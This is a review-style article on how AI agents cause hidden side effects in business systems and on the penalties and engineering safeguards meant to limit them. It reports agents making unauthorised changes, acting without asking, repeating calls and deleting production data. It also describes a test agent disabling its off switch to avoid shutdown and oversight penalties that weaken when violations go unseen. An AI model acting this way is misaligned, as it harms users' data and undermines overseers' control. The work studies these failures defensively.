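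WorldAbduct's gain over the plain agent is still unlikely to be due to chance. Across the four models, safe completions rose from 23 of 80 to 58 of 80, and every model improved. The advantage over MemoHarness is much less certain, because MemoHarness achieved 51 of 80 and the difference for each model was between one and three tasks. The researchers also tried WorldAbduct in two simulated science laboratories, where it beat WorldEvolver by one success out of 60 in one and one out of 16 in the other.

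The conditions also made learning easier than it would be in a company. The test tasks needed the same workflows as the practice tasks, so the results show that agents can reuse learned rules but not that they can anticipate new ones. During practice, an evaluator reported what had gone wrong, and every learning method could inspect the database behind the tools. WorldAbduct's instructions include an example in which changing an author's department causes an article to be flagged, and one of the benchmark's hidden workflows appears to do the same thing.

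Refusals also complicate the scores. Three categories of task count as impossible under the policies, and an agent passes them by refusing. If these are three of the ten task types, they make up six of the 20 test tasks, and an agent that refused everything without making any calls would score 30%, more than the plain agent scored with Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The plain agents' scores of 20% to 35% are not evidence that newer models handle hidden workflows better than the 2025 models that scored 2% to 8%. The two papers test different models on different numbers of tasks, and a few correct refusals could explain much of the difference.

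Both papers also use one platform and workflows that experts chose because they cause trouble. Gupta and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to other business systems because hidden workflows work similarly there. The mechanism plausibly does carry over, but the failure rates could be very different in a company where most calls trigger nothing important.

### Probing without a spare copy

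Gupta and colleagues also recommend that agents make probing calls to learn how a system behaves. WorldAbduct made more than 1,000 such calls across the four models, averaging 13 to 19 per suspected rule. Each investigation started in a fresh environment, and the researchers cleaned the system after every task. Most companies can't reset their live systems in this way.

A probe has to trigger a rule to reveal it. To learn that a fourth asset lowers an employee's clearance, the agent has to give somebody a fourth asset. On a live system, it could create an invented employee, as WorldAbduct did in its price experiment. But a new employee record might cause other workflows to order a laptop, send e-mails or notify the payroll company, and the agent may not be able to reverse those effects. Deleting the record could set off further workflows. The NRC's staff had a similar objection to testing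 a gradual loss of air pressure.

A company could build a copy of its live system for probing, but it would have to verify that the copy is isolated. SaaStr and Anthropic both wrongly assumed that theirs were. Even a well-isolated copy cannot reveal side effects that pass through outside services, because it lacks the live system's connections to them.

An agent can learn some of the same things from past audit logs without making any new changes. Every earlier equipment registration would have left a trace of the price rule, so an agent with read-only access could have found it. This works less well for rules that rarely fire, and old records may not distinguish between two possible causes that always occurred together. Asking whoever maintains the workflows may be safest in these cases. If nobody knows, a small probe on a record of no value could still be safer than discovering the side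 effect during real work.

### Side effects in plain view

Other benchmarks test agents that have the relevant information and cause side effects anyway. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives agents 201 office tasks involving e-mail, calendars and support tickets, and shows them the whole starting state. It counts the changes an agent makes beyond what the user authorised. For example, a user asks for a reply to a customer's e-mail about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. The measure resembles E(a, s) \ D(a), but it includes only the agent's own calls, so a workflow triggered by a call would not count.

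Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most of their tasks. Ambiguous requests caused many of these changes. If two e-mails fit the user's description, the agent is supposed to ask which one to use, but in 38.8% of such runs it acted without asking. On clear requests, the rate was 8.4%.

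*Task Success Is Not Enough* also reports about twice as many unauthorised changes when records depend on one another or are spread across several tools as when they are isolated. The difference comes from the ambiguous tasks, where agents were much less likely to ask for clarification if the records were linked. Links between records made little difference on the other tasks, where the published rates show unauthorised changes in roughly 9% of runs with isolated records, 9% with dependent records and 7% with records in several tools.

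*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) studies the problem in agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen. Every instruction is harmless, and the harm becomes apparent only while the agent is working. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept going and produced the harmful result. Checking only the user's request could not catch this, because the danger lies in the state of the computer.

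A simple remedy would be to describe each tool's effects better. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tried this in *CAREFUL-Bench*, using a widely used test with eight simulated services, such as a file system and a travel agency. They ran each of the 128 functions in many states and compared the state before and after. They found that 49 functions change something, and annotators classed 24 of those as destructive because they delete data, reach other people, move money or act on the physical world. The method measures effects instead of relying on descriptions, but it can miss an effect that occurs only in an untested state.

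In a further test, the tool descriptions included labels stating whether each function only reads, is destructive, or is safe to repeat. The labels made no measurable difference for any of the eight models. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for the other five. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the count fell from 201 to 193 over 800 conversations. The other seven were open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so larger models might respond differently. The prompt also never told the models to use the labels.

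The labels give much less information than an audit log or a learned rule. The label "destructive" applies to a function in every state, whereas the rules in E-Ledger specify what a call will change and under what condition. Better information does not guarantee more caution. Kovalenko and Redchych gave the models a simulated user who could approve destructive calls. Of 712 conversations that needed at least one such call, Haiku 5.5 completed six with every destructive call approved in advance, and no other model completed more than one.

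## Limiting side effects that nobody has listed

Tool labels, audit logs and learned rules help only with effects that somebody has already found. Researchers and engineers have also tried to limit harm from effects that nobody has listed. Some train an agent to disturb its surroundings as little as possible. Others restrict what an action can do, or make it reversible.

### The robot and the vase

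In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward does not depend on the vase. The designer could subtract reward for breaking the vase, but would then have to do the same for short-circuiting sockets, damaging walls and too many other things to list.

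"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version compares the present state with the starting state, but an agent penalized this way would also resist changes made by people or by nature. A better version compares the present state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. "Doing nothing" can be hard to define, though, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

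Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising influence, so that a cleaning robot would not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it did not plan to use the water there. This resembles removing dangerous states from R(s), the set of states the system can reach. But empowerment, the best-known measure of influence, counts how many outcomes an agent can choose between. A button that cuts the power to a million homes offers only two outcomes, so it scores very low.

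In the vase problem, unlike a hidden coupling, the robot may correctly predict that the vase will break, but its reward gives it no incentive to avoid breaking it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) restricts the term "side effects" to those that would remain even if the agent behaved optimally for its reward. A penalty therefore mainly addresses effects that the agent can predict but has no incentive to avoid, and it is less clear how much it can help with effects the agent doesn't foresee.

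### Two measures of impact

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step:

total reward = task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state used for comparison, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, is based on what the agent can still do afterwards. Let reach(s, x) be 1 if the agent can get from state s to state x, and 0 if it cannot. (A discounted version gives values in between, which are lower for states that take longer to reach.) With S as the set of all states:

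d(s; s′) = sum over all x in S of max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0) / |S|

In the simple version, the penalty is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but no longer can. Breaking two vases closes off more states than breaking one, so the penalty is larger. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, however small.

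Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea from states to goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it does not pursue. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for that goal after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing, written ∅:

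penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = sum over i of Q_i(s, ∅)

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The weight λ plays the same role as β. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to put flowers in the vase and another is to stand by the window, and each is worth 1 while it remains possible. Breaking the vase reduces the first to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The penalty is therefore 1, the scale is 2 and the ratio is 0.5.

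The auxiliary goals do not have to mention vases. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in their small test worlds. Their explanation is that most goals depend on the same things, so an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many.

### A penalty that works until a coupling is missing

Suppose a robot moves among 20 squares in a room where a vase is either intact or broken, which makes 40 states. It earns 10 points for delivering a box and loses 1 point per move. The direct route takes four moves, but the box knocks over the vase on the way. A second route takes six moves and a third takes eight.

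Without a penalty, the direct route scores 6 and the others score 4 and 2, so the robot breaks the vase. Relative reachability with β = 10 adds a penalty, applied here once, when the vase breaks. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 40 states. Afterwards it can reach only the 20 in which the vase is broken, so d is 20/40 and the penalty is 5. The direct route now scores 1, so the robot takes the six-move route.

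Then somebody installs a motion sensor beside the six-move route. It opens a window whenever something passes, and the draught knocks over the vase at once. The robot's model of the room does not include the sensor:

| Route | Score without penalty | Penalty in the robot's model | Score in the robot's model | Actual penalty | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, four moves | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
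| Past the sensor, six moves | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Long way round, eight moves | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The model predicts that the vase will stay intact whether the robot takes the second route or does nothing, so the difference is zero whatever the value of β. If its model included the sensor, the robot would take the eight-move route.

An agent that learns from experience could do better. If the robot trains in this room and can observe the vase, it may break the vase many times and learn that the second route loses 5 points, without ever learning why. Such repeated damage is acceptable in a simulation but rarely on a live database. If the draught knocks over a vase in the next room, where the robot can't observe it, the penalty stays at zero however long the robot trains.

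### Trouble with the baseline

The choice of baseline can itself cause side effects. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in small simulated worlds, including one where a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi was harmless but irreversible, so agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility, with the starting state as the baseline, took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

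The inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, solved this problem but caused another. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise have fallen off the end of a belt and broken. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, an intact vase counted as a deviation. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

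Turner and colleagues introduced a stepwise baseline, which compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step. Each change is penalized only once, so an agent that has rescued something has no reason to undo the rescue. But a comparison over a single step can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a belt and it breaks three steps later, the agent isn't penalized for the break, because by then the vase would break even if the agent did nothing.

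In one test, comparing an action with doing nothing for a single step greatly understates the action's effect. An agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables an off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns 1 point per step, and each later point counts for 0.996 of the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference, 1, even though the agent would be shut down if it kept doing nothing. The version that learned without a model of its world failed this test. An agent with a model can correct the comparison by simulating later steps, but only for delayed effects that the model includes.

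Lindner and colleagues describe further problems:

- Doing nothing can be dangerous. For an agent driving a car, the baseline is a crash, and Krakovna and colleagues note that such an agent would pay no penalty for side effects that the crash would also cause, such as spilled coffee.
- Some offsetting is useful. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it behind it, so that the wind doesn't knock anything over. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to close it.
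- A measure can count the wrong thing. If a chemical plant's penalty depends on the mass of its waste, the agent may choose a process with a little toxic waste over one with a lot of harmless waste.
- In a chaotic environment, every action changes a great deal, so a strong penalty stops the agent from acting at all. The useful range of λ may be narrow, and a designer who lowers it in steps could jump straight from paralysis to unsafe behaviour.

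The first problem resembles the one the NRC found in the switch to the sump, where no failure mode was always preferable.

### SafeLife

Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between all pairs of states, which is practical only in very small worlds. *SafeLife* provided a harder test. It is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) presents the game as a way to measure progress and calls side effects a large, unsolved problem. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Green patterns do not affect its score, and side effects are measured by how much the agent has disturbed them compared with what would have happened naturally.

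The game itself couples the agent's position to the cells nearby. No cell can come to life or die in the eight squares around the agent, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking past.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal. A program learned it from images that the agent collected while moving at random, so nobody told the agent which cells mattered. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

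| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These results are encouraging because the world has billions of states and the penalty contained no description of green cells. The agents learned from experience, so they could pick up a coupling that nobody had described. But they trained for about five million steps, and the researchers tested them in the same environments. The penalty also did not prevent harmful mistakes during training. In one set of tests, setting the penalty's weight too high made the agent stop moving.

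A simpler penalty on any change from the starting state limited side effects better in two of the three static tasks, but the agent earned less reward. The penalty failed when new cells appeared at random, and the agent usually earned no reward.

### Penalties after 2025

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) concludes that impact measures remain limited to fairly simple environments because they need observable states, while advanced agents work in environments that nobody can observe completely. This is the central difficulty for hidden couplings. Some researchers still build on the earlier designs. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only changes for the worse.

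*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller models or simple safety checks. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing, and the penalty is the sum of the differences between the scores. The agent chooses the action with the highest value after subtracting λ times the penalty.

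Nobody has to guess λ, because the system adjusts it after each action:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − target)

The loss is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5%, one violation raises λ by 0.95η and each safe action lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 safe actions cancel out one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate cannot exceed the target if enough caution eliminates violations. In tests on software repair and on games that score ethical violations, the measured rates closely matched the targets.

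The guarantee covers only violations that someone detects. An overseer that does not know about a workflow will score an action that damages it much like the cautious alternative, so the penalty will be small. If nobody notices the damage either, the loss is 0, and the agent becomes slightly less cautious each time.

### Previews

Engineers can limit an agent from outside, without changing its goals. The mildest restriction is a preview, which shows what an action would change before it takes effect.

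Some previews compare a request with a record of the system. Terraform, for example, can list everything it is about to remove. At DataTalks.Club, that list would have included the course platform, but somebody would still have had to read it. This kind of preview shows only the couplings that are in the record. For the employee with too many assets, a preview that showed only the new assignment would not run the workflows, so the employee would appear to keep level 3 clearance.

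Other previews make the change inside a database transaction, a group of changes that the database saves or cancels as a whole. For the duplicate customer with 40 orders, the program could delete the customer, count the rows in every table, and then cancel the transaction. The counts would be down by 1 customer, 40 orders and 120 items, even if nobody had known that the tables were linked.

This kind of trial reveals couplings inside the database, but it does not trigger programs that wait for a permanent change. If a workflow sends a message to an outside service during the trial, cancelling the trial does not recall the message. The state can also change between the preview and the action, as it did for Amazon's slow Enactor, so the server should reject requests based on outdated records.

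### Undo and its limits

An undo can work by reversing each action or by restoring an earlier copy of the state. The difference matters most for hidden couplings.

When the agent assigned asset D, the workflows lowered the employee's clearance and took D away. A program that reverses the agent's actions would try to remove D, which is already gone. The clearance would stay at level 2, because the workflows lowered it, not the agent. Restoring a full copy of the database would return the clearance to level 3 even if nobody knew about the workflows, but it would also erase any work other people had done since the copy was made.

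Neither method covers effects outside the system. A recipient may already have read a message, and a customer may already have spent a refund. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensating action is a separate operation, with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. It also argues that an error message does not prove that the original action had no effect.

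*SAFEFLOW* (2025) records the dependencies between an agent's steps in a graph, so that a failure rolls back only the affected steps. This helps with those dependencies, but the graph would not include a workflow that nobody recorded.

*NaSh* (2025) proposes that services report how to undo each call, and until when. A service that calls others would also pass on their limits. For example, if a travel service allows cancellation for 24 hours but the hotel behind it allows only two, the agent would get the two-hour deadline without knowing about the hotel. This is one of the few proposals that would carry information back from systems the agent cannot see. It depends on every developer along the chain writing an undo routine, and some actions would have none.

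### Holding effects back

A program can delay irreversible effects until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Cordon* (2026) queues external effects and releases them only after checking the whole task. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) likewise treats a sequence of an agent's steps as one unit, which becomes final only if it meets the task's conditions.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a system that handles each call according to how easily it can be reversed:

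| Kind of effect | Example | What happens during the task | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel booking | Takes effect immediately | Atomix cancels it, perhaps for a fee |
| Can wait | Change to a local file | Atomix holds it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Confirmation e-mail | Atomix holds it and tells the agent that it is queued | Atomix never sends it |

Atomix also waits for earlier work on the same resources to finish before it makes the effects final. This would help with the two agents that overwrote each other's price list.

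The researchers tested Atomix on customer-service tasks for a simulated shop, using GPT-4.1 and giving every call a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving stray effects. Replaying the task from saved checkpoints did practically as well, with 16 of 30, while six other designs scored 0% to 7%. Because there were only 30 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Atomix is wide, from about 37% to 75%. The fault rate was deliberately extreme, so the scores do not predict performance in normal use.

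In a separate test, Atomix stopped all 500 e-mails it should have stopped and released all 500 valid ones. Holding effects back has a clear advantage here over replaying from checkpoints, which cannot recall a sent e-mail.

These results depend on someone describing, for each tool, which resources a call touches and whether its effect is reversible. Mohammadi and colleagues say that a description that is too broad only slows Atomix down, but one that is too narrow can let conflicting changes through. A hidden workflow makes a description too narrow. If changing a booking automatically notifies the guest and the description omits this, Atomix will treat the change as reversible and let it proceed, and the notice will go out at once.

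### Agents that reverse their own repairs

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a group of language-model agents that repair faults in cloud services. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it and try to fix it. *POLAR* (2026) explains that an undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken, and the system measures how severe the fault is after each attempt. If an attempt made matters worse, the undo agent reverses its actions, and the repair can start again from the earlier state.

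STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two sets of test problems, according to the review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026). Undo can therefore make an agent more capable as well as safer, because the agent can reverse a failed attempt and try again.

However, the severity measure is a single number. A repair that clears every alert but deletes an old backup would probably pass, because nothing the number tracks has got worse. The benchmarks reward successful repairs, so they do not show how often this happens. The review also cautions that every report of such agents in production comes from the company that built them, and nobody has independently replicated the results.

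Agents recover less well when they do not know whether a call worked. *UndoBench* (2026), which measures recovery separately from ordinary task performance, found severe duplicate side effects when a call succeeded but its acknowledgement was lost. The main tests used two small models, and a later extension added Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2.

Stronger models repeat calls too. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites a study by Li in which frontier agents repeated a change in 56% to 74% of runs where the first attempt was still under way or had been delivered twice. A server can prevent most duplicates by giving each request a unique key and ignoring keys it has already seen. In Li's study, such keys cut repeated changes from 28% to 4%. They work without a list of what each call affects, but only if the server supports them.

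### Delayed deletion and separate backups

With delayed deletion, a system hides data first and erases it later. The delay protects against unwanted deletions whatever their cause, including a cascade through linked records, but only if every route to deletion has it. Not every route at Railway had the delay when PocketOS lost its volume.

The delay does not stop the effects of missing data, such as the lost reservations at the rental counters, and it does nothing about overwritten values, such as the wrong price in a shared list. Somebody also has to notice the loss before the delay ends.

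A separate backup also preserves overwritten values, and it can last much longer. It has to be out of reach of whatever destroys the original, so it needs a different account, different credentials and a different deletion rule. The backups at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS did not meet this requirement. A backup cannot undo a data leak, and restoring one loses anything added since it was made. If an error goes unnoticed for months, every surviving copy may contain it. Restoring an old copy can also make a company's records inconsistent with those of its partners, for example if a bank has a record of refunds that the restored database lacks.

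### Narrow permissions

A token that could change only web addresses would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, whatever the agent believed about the volume. Restricted permissions work even when an agent misunderstands its surroundings or disregards its instructions. They also remove states from R(s), much as a lock on the factory's valve does.

But workflows often have their own permissions. An agent that is only allowed to assign equipment can still lower an employee's clearance if it triggers a workflow that has permission to change it. The agent's effective permissions therefore include those of every program it can trigger directly or indirectly, such as a deployment pipeline. An engineer would need the complete dependency graph to determine them all. It is easier to narrow the workflows' permissions as well as the agent's, so that no single workflow can do much damage.

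### Starting with a small share

In a staged rollout, engineers apply a change to a few machines or records and look for problems before changing the rest. An agent that has to update 2,000 records could change ten, wait for any delayed workflows, and compare the audit log with the changes it expected.

The chance that the first stage reveals a side effect depends on how common the side effect is. Suppose engineers start with 100 of 10,000 machines. If the change harms one machine in 50, the chance that it harms at least one of the 100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If it harms one in 1,000, the chance is only about 10%.

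Couplings that depend on scale are harder to catch with a staged rollout. If 1% of the German wind turbines had reconnected first, the frequency would hardly have moved, and the reconnection rule would have looked safe. Starting with a small stage also offers no protection if the change affects something everyone shares, such as the address record for DynamoDB.

### Asking a person

Many companies require a person to approve irreversible steps. Kovalenko and Redchych give each tool in a simulated office one of four labels for whether it only calculates, reads data, makes a correctable change, or does something irreversible. Sending an e-mail belongs in the last group because the sender can't undo it once the recipient has read it. The agent has to propose an irreversible step and wait for an answer.

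Before training, one small model made 94 deletions or sends without confirmation in a set of test tasks. Training raised its success rate on familiar kinds of task from 53% to 99%, but the habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly to tools the model had not seen. Adding labels to the new tools' descriptions helped only a little. Companies should therefore make the server reject unconfirmed deletions rather than rely on the agent to ask.

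Approval also depends on what the person can see. Grigorev approved the destroy command because he misunderstood the state file in the same way the agent did. A manager asked "Assign asset D?" would probably say yes, because the question doesn't mention clearance. Under the four labels, the assignment would count as a correctable change, so the manager might not be asked at all.

Showing the reviewer the results of a trial run would help, because these can include effects that neither the agent nor the reviewer expected. Sending approval requests to whoever maintains the affected system, instead of whoever gave the agent its task, would also help. Both take time, which limits how often a company can use them. If an agent asks for 200 approvals a day and one in 2,000 is harmful, the reviewer will see a harmful request about once every ten days, and may have stopped reading carefully by then.

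### Safeguards with couplings of their own

Perrow's warning about added safeguards also applies to the measures described above, because each can connect things that were separate before. AWS's health checks were a safeguard, and they removed working servers. Delayed deletion can fill a disk that other programs need. With a two-day delay, an agent that creates and deletes a 50-gigabyte test database ten times a day would keep a terabyte of deleted data on disk. An undo agent needs permission to change everything it might have to restore. A staged rollout deliberately runs old and new versions side by side, as Knight Capital did by accident.

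The objection applies less to safeguards that do not act, such as a missing permission or an offline backup, because they have no program that a false signal could trigger. An automatic rollback does, so its side effects depend on the system's state, like those of any other automated action. Where a passive safeguard is enough, it is usually the better choice, though it can still do harm by blocking a needed action, for instance if an agent lacks permission to restart a failed service at night. For safeguards that have to act, engineers can cap how much they change at once, as AWS decided to do with its load balancers.

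Combining safeguards helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. For example, a single token might be able to bypass the deletion delay and erase the backup. A company can test for this by creating a storage volume of worthless data, deleting it with the agent's token, and trying to restore it.
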